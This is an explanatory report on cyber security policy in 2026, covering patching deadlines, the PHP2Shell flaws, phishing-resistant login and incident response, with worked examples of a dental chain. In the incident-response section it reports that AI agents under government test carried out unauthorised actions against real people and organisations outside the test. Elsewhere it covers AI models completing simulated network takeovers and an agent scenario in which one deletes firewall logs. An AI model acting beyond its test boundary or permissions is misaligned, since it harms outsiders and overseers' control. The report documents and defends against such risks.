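The calendar flaw shows why the Australian agency worries about combinations of flaws. An attacker tricks one employee into revealing a password and logs in to the office network. The attacker then reads the calendar's settings, uses the directory password to identify the administrators, and goes after their accounts. None of these steps would look urgent in a report that rates each flaw separately. Noticing that they fit together used to take an expert and a lot of time. Mythos Preview had already combined several Linux flaws into a complete takeover, so finding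 such combinations is getting easier.

Under CISA's scheme, agencies likewise assess one flaw at a time. Even a flaw that gives total control of an internal server can wait for the next rebuild if it is not in the catalog and attackers can't automate its use. If attackers start to exploit it, CISA can add it to the catalog, which cuts the deadline to 14 days or fewer, but by then the first victims have already been attacked.

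The case for CISA's approach is that staff have limited time. Suppose an agency's team learns of 1,000 flaws a month, 10 of them urgent, and can deal with 500. If it works through them in no particular order, about five of the urgent ones will still be open at the end of the month. If it can defer 600, it has time for all 10 urgent ones and the other 390. Attackers who chain flaws together also need a first flaw to get in, so an agency that fixes its exposed systems within three days makes the minor flaws behind them harder to reach. However, an attacker with a stolen password can get past those systems without using a flaw.

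The example overstates the saving, because software makers usually bundle fixes. One monthly update for an operating system may fix a hundred flaws, so a team that installs it for the worst one also fixes the other ninety-nine. Whether to prioritise therefore depends largely on how much work and disruption one more patch involves. A laptop that updates itself overnight needs almost no extra work, so there is no good reason to leave minor flaws open. CISA's order of priority makes more sense for a hospital server that needs a week of tests and a planned outage. Updating by default handles both cases, since the organisation patches everything it can patch easily and has to justify each exception.

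CISA's approach also depends on how many attacks cannot be automated. Agencies can leave a flaw until the next upgrade only if attackers cannot reliably automate its use, and AI is making more attacks possible to automate. FedRAMP already requires cloud providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless they have evidence otherwise. If CISA applied the same assumption to agencies, the lowest tier would be empty, and every flaw now in it would have a 60-day deadline. According to Automox, CISA will review the deadlines every year and tighten them if attackers' AI improves.

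### Faulty patches and machines that cannot stop

Organisations test patches because some break things. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and grounded flights around the world. It updated security software rather than patching a flaw, but it reached customers automatically, which is how NCSC-UK wants most updates to arrive.

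Installing patches in stages removes much of this risk. Suppose the dental chain installs 100 patches a year without testing, one of them breaks the booking system, and closing all forty clinics for a day costs £60,000. If the chain installs each patch at two clinics first and waits a day, the faulty one costs about £3,000. The other 38 clinics stay vulnerable for a day longer, which is much less risky than a fortnight's delay for testing. Staging catches only faults that appear quickly, and it is harder for an organisation with a single large system.

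Factory equipment is the hardest to patch quickly. A stoppage costs the window company £15,000 a day, and an update to its cutting-line controller might take half a day, including safety checks. Monthly updates would cost £90,000 a year. Daily updates would stop the line for half of every working day, so nobody could follow the Australian advice literally for this equipment. The June signatories specifically asked for faster patching of operational systems, but did not say how to pay for the stoppages.

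CISA's tests suit such equipment somewhat better. Once the controller is off the internet, most of its flaws can wait for 60 days or for the next overhaul. A flaw in the catalog that is automatable and gives total control would still have a three-day deadline, even on a machine outsiders can't reach. Agencies that would have severe difficulty installing a patch have to contact CISA, as the law firm Wiley Rein explained in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). The firm also found no guidance on flaws that have no patch. In practice the factory will usually isolate the machine or add other safeguards while it waits.

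### How quickly organisations patch

Verizon's 2026 breach report provides the main evidence on how quickly organisations patch. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities in the KEV catalog in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to a CISA blog post quoted by CyberScoop. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, Heaton reports. The catalog lists flaws that attackers are known to use, so organisations are unlikely to do better with other flaws.

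The percentages do little to explain the fall from 38% to 26%. A company that patched 95 of its 100 servers has presumably not "fully" fixed the flaw, although it is much safer than one that patched none. Butera and a colleague wrote in the same post that defenders were "already struggling to keep up" while AI increased the pace of discovery. On that view, the fall may reflect a longer list of flaws as much as slower patching. Both years also predate Mythos, so the figures can't show whether the 2026 warnings had any effect.

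CISA tested its scheme on one large agency's records before issuing the directive. Only 1% of the vulnerabilities would have had a three-day deadline, and the agency could have deferred more than 60% to the next upgrade. AFCEA reported these as figures for federal agencies in general, but The Record and CyberScoop make clear that they come from a single agency. Even 1% can be a lot of work, since an agency with 200,000 open flaws across its machines would have 2,000 to fix in three days, although one patch might fix many of them.

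Butera said CISA had chosen three days over 24 hours because it believed agencies could manage three. But Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalog at CISA and now works for the security company runZero, expected three-day deadlines to be frequent and was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet them. Lawyers at Wiley Rein called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and worried that others would mistake them for a schedule every organisation should follow.

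CISA wrote that it publishes its three answers for every vulnerability. But according to Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, only 45.8% of listed vulnerabilities had ratings when the directive came out, so agencies would have to judge more than half of them themselves. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells the missing ratings and so has an interest in the gap. The gap is still plausible, and the Australian agency had predicted in April that ratings would fall behind.

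The deadlines had some effect before they became compulsory. ComplianceHub.Wiki reported that when CISA added old flaws to the catalog in August 2026, it gave agencies until 29 August to fix two and until 9 September to fix four others. That eleven-day gap matches the difference between the 3-day and 14-day tiers.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

Flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, tested the scheme severely in the autumn. In 2024 researchers found several PHP bugs that nobody could exploit at the time, and the maintainers left them unfixed. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif built working exploits in 2026 with help from AI. Calif reported its findings privately to the PHP Foundation, which looks after the software. The press called the flaws PHP2Shell.

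In *php2shell*, Deniz (2026) explains the two main flaws. In the first, if a request hit its memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could keep half-prepared data and use it later. In the second, a crash could leave PHP pointing at memory from an earlier visitor's request. An attacker who timed either of these well could run commands on the server without logging in.

On 20 October, while the repair work was still private, a report on the flaws leaked onto a popular technology forum, and PHP's maintainers released the patches the next day. Until the patches came out, the official advice was to take websites offline. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) describes how the leak turned a routine release into a rushed one, with some owners shutting their sites as a precaution.

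Some attackers started even before the leak. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempts came on 17 October, four days before the patches, and that mass activity began soon after the patches were released. No patching rule could have helped a website in those four days. After that, the rules give very different dates for patching.

| Rule or measure | When the site would have had its patch |
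|---|---|
| Patching every day | 22 October |
| NCSC-UK's five days | 26 October |
| CISA's order to federal agencies | 29 October |
| Cyber Essentials' 14 days | 4 November |
| Verizon's median of 43 days | 3 December |

*CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026), published on 27 October, reports CISA's deadline. The deadline fell eight days after the patch was released, even though the flaws were on public websites and gave attackers control of the server. The directive's own deadlines were not yet compulsory, but the case shows a weakness in them. If a three-day deadline is counted from the day a flaw is added to the catalog, it can end more than a week after the patch appears. Agencies that had already found the flaws on their systems would have had to start counting earlier.

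InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that many operators spent the day finding out whether they ran PHP, where to get the right package and how to tell that it had installed, which took longer than installing the patch. Deniz patched more than 300 websites within 24 hours and partly credited an up-to-date list of which servers ran which version. His post promotes the tool that kept the list, but a spreadsheet would have worked too. Operators running PHP 8.1 or older had more work, because those versions had lost support and the maintainers offered only minimal source-code fixes, which operators had to build in themselves.

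Temporary defences did not hold up well. The internet company Cloudflare invited people to break through its filters using the PHP flaws, and a researcher succeeded. Another researcher broke into an unpatched test server, baited with $2,000 in Bitcoin, in about 19 hours. The entrants in both contests were skilled and knew what to look for, so ordinary criminals may have needed longer.

The feared wave of break-ins didn't come in October. Late that month, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that the security practitioner Adrian Sanabria had seen attacks succeed against decoy servers but no evidence of a real breach. He put this down to luck, because the flaws were very hard to exploit and the public exploits he found did not work. Fast patching and the shutdowns may also have helped, but nobody can separate the two effects. In December,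 Irei's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) asked whether the industry had overreacted.

Organisations that patched in October had to patch again a month later. *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in November researchers described another flaw that reopened the same route. If something interrupts PHP while it overwrites a visitor's session data, an attacker who controls the new data could again run commands on the server.

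This case supports both sides of the argument about minor flaws. Bugs that experts had dismissed as harmless became dangerous in two years, much as the Australian agency had warned. But it was the maintainers who had dismissed them, and their users had no patch to install, so even daily patching would not have fixed the bugs any sooner. Sanabria's advice for the second week followed the same logic as CISA's tests. PHP also runs inside old routers, storage devices and office equipment, and he advised fixing public websites first and treating the rest as low risk as long as no untrusted network could reach them.

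## Controlling who can log in and what they can reach

Patching software won't keep out an attacker who has a working password. In practical action 4, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies asked leaders to limit who can reach critical systems, "enforce strong authentication" and review permissions regularly. They didn't define a critical system, say which login methods count as strong, or suggest how often to review permissions. Some of the agencies had given more detail on these points elsewhere.

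### From one password to forty clinics

Suppose each of the dental chain's forty clinics has 2,500 patients. A receptionist gets a text message that seems to come from the IT department, with a link to a copy of the booking system's login page. She enters her password and the six-digit code from her phone, and the attackers use both to log in as her. Hackers need an average of eight minutes to log in, according to data collected by the security company Elastic and reported in *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in* (Pogorelec, 2026).

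The receptionist needs only one clinic's records. Two years ago she covered for a colleague at head office, so the IT technician gave her access to the records of all forty clinics, and nobody took it away. With her access, the attackers copy 100,000 records instead of 2,500. In a shared folder they find the password of an administrator account that has no second login step. They use that account to create one of their own, delete the backups and encrypt the booking system.

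| What the attackers do | What would stop them |
|---|---|
| Log in with the password and code from the fake page | A login method that a fake page cannot capture |
| Copy the records of all forty clinics | Access limited to the receptionist's own clinic, with regular reviews |
| Find an administrator's password in a shared folder | Regular searches for exposed passwords, and a secure place to store them |
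| Log in as the administrator | A second login step, and administrator access only from designated computers |
| Create an account and delete the backups | Separate accounts for managing users and for managing backups |

Several of these controls apply least privilege, the principle that each account should have only the access its job requires. But a regional manager may need the records of all forty clinics, so the same trick would still work on the manager. Reviews can also become a formality if a busy clinic manager approves a long list of names without reading it. Access that expires unless someone renews it is safer, because the account closes if everyone forgets about it.

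### How attackers get past ordinary multi-factor login

Ordinary multi-factor authentication stops an attacker who has only guessed or bought a password, but not the fake page in the example, which can pass the user's code to the real site before it expires. In 2024, attackers were already using this method, known as adversary-in-the-middle, according to ITPro's *Microsoft logs 600 million identity attacks per day*.

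Phishing-resistant authentication does away with the code. When the receptionist sets up a passkey, her phone creates two linked keys, a private one that she never sees and a public one that it gives to the booking system. Each login then has four steps:

1. The site sends her device a random number.
2. Her browser checks the site's address, and the device looks for a key that belongs to that address.
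3. She unlocks the key with a fingerprint or PIN, and the device uses it to sign the number.
4. The site checks the signature with the public key.

A fake page has a different address, so the device has no key for it. The receptionist can't give away the secret because she doesn't know it. Hardware keys that plug into a computer work in much the same way.

Attackers can still get around the login. After a successful login, the site gives the browser a session token, a temporary pass that saves the user from logging in again for every page. SpyCloud's *Top takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* notes that malicious software on the computer can copy this token, and that multi-factor authentication protects only the moment of login. An attacker can also phone the help desk, claim to be a receptionist with a lost phone, and ask for a new login. And if the booking system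 still accepts passwords and codes as an alternative, attackers will use them, so the chain also has to switch off the old method.

### Which agencies were more exact

The most detailed earlier rules are in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight maturity model* (2017), which the agency last updated in November 2023. It sets three levels of protection, each meant to protect against more capable attackers than the one before. Level One used to let organisations choose their login factors, and some relied on security questions. The agency's *Essential Eight maturity model changes* (2025) explains that it responded by requiring something the user has, such as a phone or hardware key.

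The table compares these levels with the June statement and its two follow-ups (Canada's statement of 24 June and the Australian board guidance of August).

| Document | Login | Permissions and administrators |
|---|---|---|
| June statement | "Strong authentication", with no definition | Limit access to critical systems and review permissions regularly |
| Essential Eight, Level One | Multi-factor for online services, including all those with sensitive data | Check first requests for administrator access; give administrators a separate account for that work |
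| Essential Eight, Level Two | Phishing-resistant for staff, and available to customers | End administrator access after 12 months unless someone revalidates it, or after 45 days without use |
| Essential Eight, Level Three | Phishing-resistant for customers and for data stores too | Give administrators only the access their duties require, and only when they need it |
| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, June 2026 | Phishing-resistant | No specific advice |
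| Australian Signals Directorate, August 2026 | Phishing-resistant, with older methods that bypass it switched off | Review all access periodically, remove unused accounts and limit who can create new ones |

An organisation that sends login codes by text message could claim to have followed the June statement but would not meet Level Two. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security had asked for phishing-resistant login on all accounts that spring, so the signatories could have used that more exact term without asking for anything new. The NSA has also given multi-factor authentication a higher priority since 2018.

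The Essential Eight's expiry dates wouldn't have helped the receptionist, because they apply only to administrators and other users with privileged access. The August guidance does cover her, because it asks organisations to review everyone's access against their current role, but it doesn't specify how often.

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to stronger logins. If the dental chain has 400 staff and buys each of them two £25 hardware keys, one as a spare, it pays £20,000. If a break-in would cost £2 million, cutting the yearly chance of one by a single percentage point would recover the cost of the keys within a year. Passkeys on staff's own phones would cost less, though some employees may object to using those phones for work.

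Australian government entities must reach Level Two, which requires phishing-resistant login. The 22% compliance figure for 2025 covers all eight measures, so it doesn't show how many entities fell short on logins. iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years* reports a plan to phase out the levels. The replacement, the Australian Signals Directorate's *ASD Essentials*, has separate chapters for office IT, cloud services and operational technology. Organisations will report on their security area by area, according to iTnews' *ASD’s Essential Eight replacement moves away from maturity ladder*. That should make it easier to tell an entity with weak logins from one that is slow to patch.

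### Accounts for software and AI agents

Programs also have accounts. The dental chain's backup program logs in to a server at each clinic every night, using a secret key stored in a file. Nobody is there to touch a hardware key, so the usual second step isn't available. Technicians are also often reluctant to change the stored key in case something stops working. Help Net Security's *What Microsoft’s 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement* notes that many organisations have gaps in multi-factor authentication for such accounts.

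The June signatories didn't mention credentials for service accounts, which are accounts that programs use. At Level Two, the Essential Eight requires the passwords of these accounts to be long, unique and unpredictable. In August the Australian Signals Directorate added that organisations should keep keys in approved secure stores, search their code and shared folders for stray keys, and never use the same credentials for two accounts.

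AI agents make access harder to control, because they choose their own actions and may need to use many systems. On 1 May 2026, seven weeks before the June statement, the Australian Signals Directorate released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which all six agencies wrote together. In one scenario in the guidance, an agent approves purchases and writes to suppliers. To avoid delays, the organisation gives it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and checks its permissions only at the start. Attackers then take over one of the agent's minor tools and use it to change contracts and approve payments. These actions appear in the logs as the work of a trusted agent, so nobody notices for some time.

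In another scenario, an employee outside the IT team asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to delete files, so it deletes the logs and the evidence in them. The agent's access is part of the problem, but the agent also needs to check whether the employee has the right to give that order.

The agencies recommended several controls that would have helped in these cases:

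- Each agent has its own identity and keys, and systems refuse any agent that is missing from a central register.
- Credentials expire when the job is finished.
- Systems check permission at every request instead of once at start-up.
- A person approves actions with serious consequences, and people, not the agent, decide which actions those are.
- Agents cannot change their own privileges.

They also advised using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out the purchasing agent. Many organisations will probably ignore that advice, since an agent with access to very little can't save them much work.

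Software accounts may already be a common target. Muncaster (2026), in *NHIs Now the Number One Corporate Entry Point for Hackers*, reports SpyCloud's claim that "non-human identities", including AI agents, are now the most likely way into a company. SpyCloud sells protection against stolen credentials, and larger studies rank entry routes differently.

### How often attackers use a login

Stolen logins began 13% of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 report, while software flaws began 31%. This was the first time in the report's 19-year history that stolen logins did not rank first, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Verizon counts deception separately. Phishing began 16% of breaches, and pretexting, in which an attacker invents a story to win someone's trust, often over the phone, began 6%. If the categories don't overlap, stolen logins and deception together account for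 35%, slightly more than software flaws. Phone and text-message attacks are a growing concern because people fall for them more easily than for email attacks. In simulated attacks, their median success rate was 40% higher.

In July 2026, Sophos reported that phishing, password guessing and other attacks on identity had overtaken software flaws as a way to deliver ransomware (Palmer, 2026, *Compromised Logins Surge as the Most Common Entry Point for Ransomware*). Cisco's Talos team reported the same month that phishing was the main way in among the incidents it investigated (Palmer, 2026, *Phishing Dominates as Initial Entry Method for Cyber-Attacks*). These findings may differ from Verizon's largely because Sophos combined categories that Verizon keeps apart. Sophos also looked only at ransomware, and Cisco only at its own cases.

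Attackers also use stolen logins after they have broken in. They misused credentials at some point in 39% of breaches, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*. That is three times the share that began with a stolen login, so many attackers evidently get in some other way and then find a password, as they did in the shared folder.

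Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) reports that multi-factor authentication can block over 99% of identity attacks, but this figure doesn't show how much better passkeys are than codes. More than 97% of identity attacks are attempts on passwords, according to The Record's *Microsoft warns of a 32% surge in identity hacks*, and most of those are crude guesses that almost any second step would stop. The attacks that passkeys were designed to stop are among the 1% or so that the 99% figure leaves out.

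Adoption figures are patchy. ITPro reported that only 41% of Microsoft's enterprise customers used any kind of multi-factor authentication in 2024, though the share has probably risen since. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports 99.97% coverage for phishing-resistant login inside the company. This shows that a very large organisation can do it, though Microsoft makes the login software itself. Permissions seem to take longer to fix than logins. Verizon tracked cloud accounts at outside suppliers and found that half of the problems with multi-factor authentication were resolved within a month, while resolving half of the weak passwords and wrong permissions took almost eight months.

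### Does faster flaw-finding make logins less important?

If AI gives attackers more flaws to use, they will need passwords less often. The flaw in the window company's gateway, for example, let strangers take control without logging in, so a passkey would not have stopped them. Verizon's data predate Mythos, so they can't show whether such attacks have become more common since then.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warned that attackers already use AI to produce more convincing phishing messages, voice scams and fake video, faster and in larger numbers. According to SpyCloud's summary of Verizon's findings, phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting in. If organisations do start to patch within days, deceiving an employee may again become the easier route. Strong login therefore probably remains about as important as before.

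The case for limiting permissions has become stronger, because the limits apply however an attacker gets in. But if an attacker combines flaws to take over a whole machine, as Mythos Preview did with Linux, the permission settings on that machine no longer protect anything. Limits that a different machine enforces still hold, unless the attacker finds a flaw in that machine too. For example, a records server can still refuse the receptionist's requests for patient records from other clinics.

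Administrator accounts are the obvious place to start, since they can do the most damage and there are few of them. Microsoft counts passkeys and tiered administration among the best safeguards. Tiered administration keeps the most powerful accounts away from everyday systems. If the dental chain has three administrators, it could give them hardware keys and separate accounts within a week, well before it finishes reviewing the access of all 400 staff.

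## Expecting breaches and preparing to contain them

An attacker may still get in through a zero-day or a deceived employee even if an organisation closes its unneeded connections, patches within days and gives every employee a passkey. The heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies told boards that "Breaches will occur" and listed preparing for incidents as their fifth practical action. Directors therefore have to judge security by how far intruders get and how quickly the business recovers, as well as by how many intruders it keeps out.

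The dental chain's expected yearly loss is the chance of a break-in multiplied by its cost. With an 8% chance and a £2 million cost, that is £160,000, and halving either figure saves £80,000 a year. Containment is worth more as break-ins become more likely. If AI raises the chance to 20%, halving the cost of a break-in saves £200,000 a year.

The signatories still asked organisations to prevent breaches. The first four practical actions mainly keep attackers out, and there is some evidence that basic prevention works. Horne, in *NCSC CEO’s speech to mark the launch of the NCSC Annual Review*, cited insurers' research from 2024 which found that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls were 92% less likely to claim on their cyber insurance. Firms that adopt the controls are probably more careful in other ways too, so the controls may not explain all of the difference. Prevention also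 helps incident responders, since three technicians can handle one break-in but not five at once.

### From "assume breach" to "breaches will occur"

In 2018 the NSA advised defenders to assume an intruder was inside their network. Its February 2021 paper, *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model*, made that advice a guiding principle called "assume breach". Zero trust is an approach to network design in which a computer gets no special treatment for being on the office network, and every request for data must pass a check. Defenders who assume breach refuse access by default and watch activity inside the network for signs of an attacker.

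CISA gave executives a similar message in its February 2022 Shields Up campaign. It advised them to plan for the worst, which included being ready to disconnect important parts of the network. CISA also told operators of industrial equipment to test whether they could run it by hand.

In Britain, Horne said in December 2024 that the ability to carry on and recover after an attack "is often overlooked". He mentioned the attacks on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals, and on the British Library. NCSC-UK's annual review of October 2025 advised firms to plan how to operate without their IT and how to rebuild it quickly. By then attackers had hit the retailers Marks and Spencer (M&S), Co-op and Harrods. According to CyberSmart's *6 key takeaways from the NCSC Annual Report 2025* (2025), the agency considered attacks like these the most likely kind against critical infrastructure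 too.

The idea appears again in the notices about frontier AI. The Australian Signals Directorate recommended layered security on 9 April 2026, and on 30 April it asked for designs that "assume breach and restrict lateral movement". Lateral movement is an intruder's progress from one machine to the next. On 18 June NCSC New Zealand advised organisations to adopt an "assume compromised mindset". It reasoned that zero-days are hard to prevent or detect, and that AI leaves less time to patch flaws once they become public.

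These documents use similar words for two different ideas. Under the NSA's design principle, defenders act as if an intruder is already inside, so they put checks within the network and search it. The June signatories predicted that someone will get in, which leads to plans and rehearsals. An organisation can easily do one without the other. Action 5 covers testing plans, training staff, containment and recovery, but not searching for intruders already in the network.

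In June 2026, six agency heads told boards in every industry to treat a breach as a normal event. Their statement was new mainly in how bluntly it told directors this. The NSA wrote its 2021 guidance for specialists, and CISA's advice to executives came in an emergency and concerned a worst case. A board that accepts that breaches are normal should not take one break-in as proof that its security chief has failed, and it will find it harder to call the break-in unforeseeable. Horne has since warned even more bluntly that executives who fail to act will have to explain themselves "when food isn't on shelves, lights aren't on" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

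Saying bluntly that breaches are inevitable has a drawback, because a manager who neglected patching can use the same claim as an excuse. The forecast also can't be wrong, since somebody is always breached, and a company can't use it to work out how likely it is to be broken into this year.

### Practical action 5 in order

The signatories described action 5 in two sentences. To carry it out, an organisation should start with a written response plan, which can be short. The dental chain's plan would list its systems in the order it needs them back, phone numbers for its insurer, its lawyer and a firm of incident specialists, and the deadline for reporting a serious leak of personal data to the regulator, which is 72 hours in Britain. The chain needs a printed copy because attackers who encrypt its files will also encrypt the plan.

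The organisation then has to name the decision-makers in the chain, appoint a deputy for each in case they are unavailable, and write down what they can do without seeking approval.

Exercises show whether the plan works. In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator reveals an invented attack piece by piece and managers decide how to respond. It takes an afternoon and may show, for example, that two managers each expected the other to phone the insurer. A technical exercise tests whether the backups work, which a tabletop exercise can't do. Staff restore last night's backup onto clean machines and time themselves.

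Detection depends on central logs, alarms and someone who responds to them at night. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) was running seven AI models through simulated attacks, in 122 runs, AISI reports. On 28 July it noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems and contained the incident in about an hour, according to CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment*. That is fast, but the hour doesn't include the time before anyone noticed the transfers. AISI then found that some of the AI agents had carried out sustained activity outside the test, including unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

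Once staff detect an intruder, they isolate the affected machines. On a flat network, where every computer can reach every other, the only safe choice may be to disconnect all forty clinics. If each clinic has its own segment, staff can disconnect the affected one and keep the other thirty-nine online. Segmentation also slows an intruder nobody has noticed yet.

It is hard to know when to act against an intruder. The 2020 joint advisory's warning against acting too early makes sense when the intruder is a spy who has been reading email for months. But ransomware can encrypt a network overnight, so in such an attack waiting is usually riskier than acting early.

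Before restoring data from an offline backup, staff have to rebuild the system that checks logins and make sure that the backup doesn't contain the attackers' software. If the chain has 20 terabytes of X-rays and a connection of one gigabit per second, copying them back will take at least 44 hours. Its appointments and patient notes might come to 200 gigabytes and would take under half an hour to copy, so they should go first.

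Meanwhile the clinics still have patients to treat. If each clinic prints the next day's appointments every evening, with patients' phone numbers and allergies, its dentists can do most routine work from paper. After the attack on M&S, the company's general counsel told British MPs that firms should be able to run on pen and paper for a while.

### One ransomware attack with and without a plan

Suppose attackers use a receptionist's stolen password to log in to the dental chain's network at 10 p.m. on a Friday. In the first version, the chain has a flat network, no alarms at night and backups on the same network. In the second, it has an alarm, a separate network segment for each clinic, an offline backup and a plan that staff rehearsed in the spring.

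| Time | No rehearsed plan | Rehearsed plan |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 10 p.m. | Attackers start copying patient records | The same |
| Friday, 11 p.m. | Nobody notices | An alarm about bulk copying wakes the technician on call |
| Friday, 11.30 p.m. | Attackers find an administrator's password | The technician closes the receptionist's account and disconnects the booking system |
| Saturday, 3 a.m. | Attackers delete the backups and encrypt the booking system and every clinic's computers | Attackers use a second way in to encrypt one clinic's computers, but can't reach the others |
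| Monday, 8 a.m. | Staff find a ransom note, and managers argue about whom to call | Clinics open with printed appointment lists |
| Thursday | Outside specialists look for a usable copy of the data | The booking system is running again |
| Two weeks later | Clinics reopen at half capacity | Normal work |
| Six weeks later | Normal work | Normal work |

Closing all forty clinics costs £60,000 a day. Without a plan, the chain loses £600,000 over ten working days of closure and another £600,000 over twenty at half capacity. Specialists, new equipment and legal costs add £800,000, for a total of £2 million. With the plan, it loses 30% of its income for three days, or £54,000, and spends £150,000 on specialists and on letters to the patients whose records the attackers copied, for a total of £204,000.

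If the alarm, the offline backup and the exercises cost £60,000 a year, they save more than they cost on average when the yearly chance of such an attack is above about 3.3%. The security team had estimated that chance at 8%, even with monthly patching.

The chain would keep most of the saving even if the alarm failed. Suppose the attackers encrypt the whole chain's systems but the offline backup survives. The clinics work from paper for five days and lose £90,000, and the other costs stay at £800,000. The total of £890,000 is still less than half of what the unprepared chain pays. Backups can't undo theft, however, and in every version the attackers steal some patients' records.

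### What recent outages cost

Three British companies suffered long disruptions in 2025. The costs in the table come from the companies, except for the estimate for the whole economy, which comes from the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that rates the severity of cyber incidents.

| Company | What stopped | How long | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| M&S | Online orders | About six and a half weeks, from 25 April | About £300 million in operating profit, before insurance |
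| Co-op | Some ordering and stock systems | Several weeks, from the end of April | £206 million in sales and £80 million in profit in the first half of the year |
| Jaguar Land Rover | Car production | About five weeks, from 1 September | £196 million in direct costs in one quarter; £1.9 billion for the British economy |

The figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the companies. The estimate for Jaguar Land Rover is so large partly because it covers some 5,000 affected organisations, including suppliers and dealers. Many suppliers were not breached themselves, but they needed a plan for a customer that stopped ordering.

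The Co-op case gives some support for isolating systems quickly. The attackers told the BBC that the company had disconnected its own systems before they could release their ransomware, and Co-op began to recover sooner than M&S. But criminals are unreliable sources, and the difference in recovery may partly reflect the two businesses, since Co-op mostly sells food in shops while M&S relied heavily on its website. Isolation also came too late to protect the personal data of Co-op's 6.5 million members.

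In September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had issued record numbers of patches since the June statement, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November, NCSC-UK had seen "a marked rise" in AI-driven attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers were using AI agents with software built for authorised security tests, and none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Some of the attacks caused downtime, while others gave the attackers a foothold for later activity (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*), which a company that counts only outages would miss.

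In the British government's 2024 breaches survey, only 22% of businesses had a formal incident response plan, though 73% of large businesses did. Among Australian government entities, the share was 90% in 2025. These figures count written plans, and the share of organisations that have rehearsed theirs is presumably lower.

### Do internal barriers and monitoring still slow AI?

AISI tests AI models' hacking ability on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported results on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that runs from exploring a corporate network to taking full control of it. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's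 results were still improving with more computing power at the test's limit, so an attacker with a bigger budget might succeed more often.

The network was small and weakly defended, with no active defenders or defensive tools. The model already had access to it and was not penalised for actions that would normally set off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

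AISI's account gives only limited support to the Australian Signals Directorate's more optimistic view that segmentation often stopped the model. Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the IT sections, and AISI warned that this did not necessarily show the model was weak against industrial systems. A newer version of the model soon completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. It was the first model to do so, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

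On 1 December AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which reports results from a much harder range. Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and NCSC-UK reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI had deliberately left a weak route through its earlier ranges, but not through this one.

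| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The two successful models formed and tested hypotheses about the network and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The models ran without OpenAI's safeguards against misuse, so the public could not simply repeat the attack with the released version.

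Zero Energy also became an accidental test of the "assume breach" principle. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login credentials. In effect they began with a foothold, and internal defences did not stop either Astra model in any completed run. This is strong evidence against relying on barriers alone. The success rates don't measure how much segmentation slowed the models, because the network also had other controls. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting outside and inside the network separately, which should at least distinguish breaking in from moving around.

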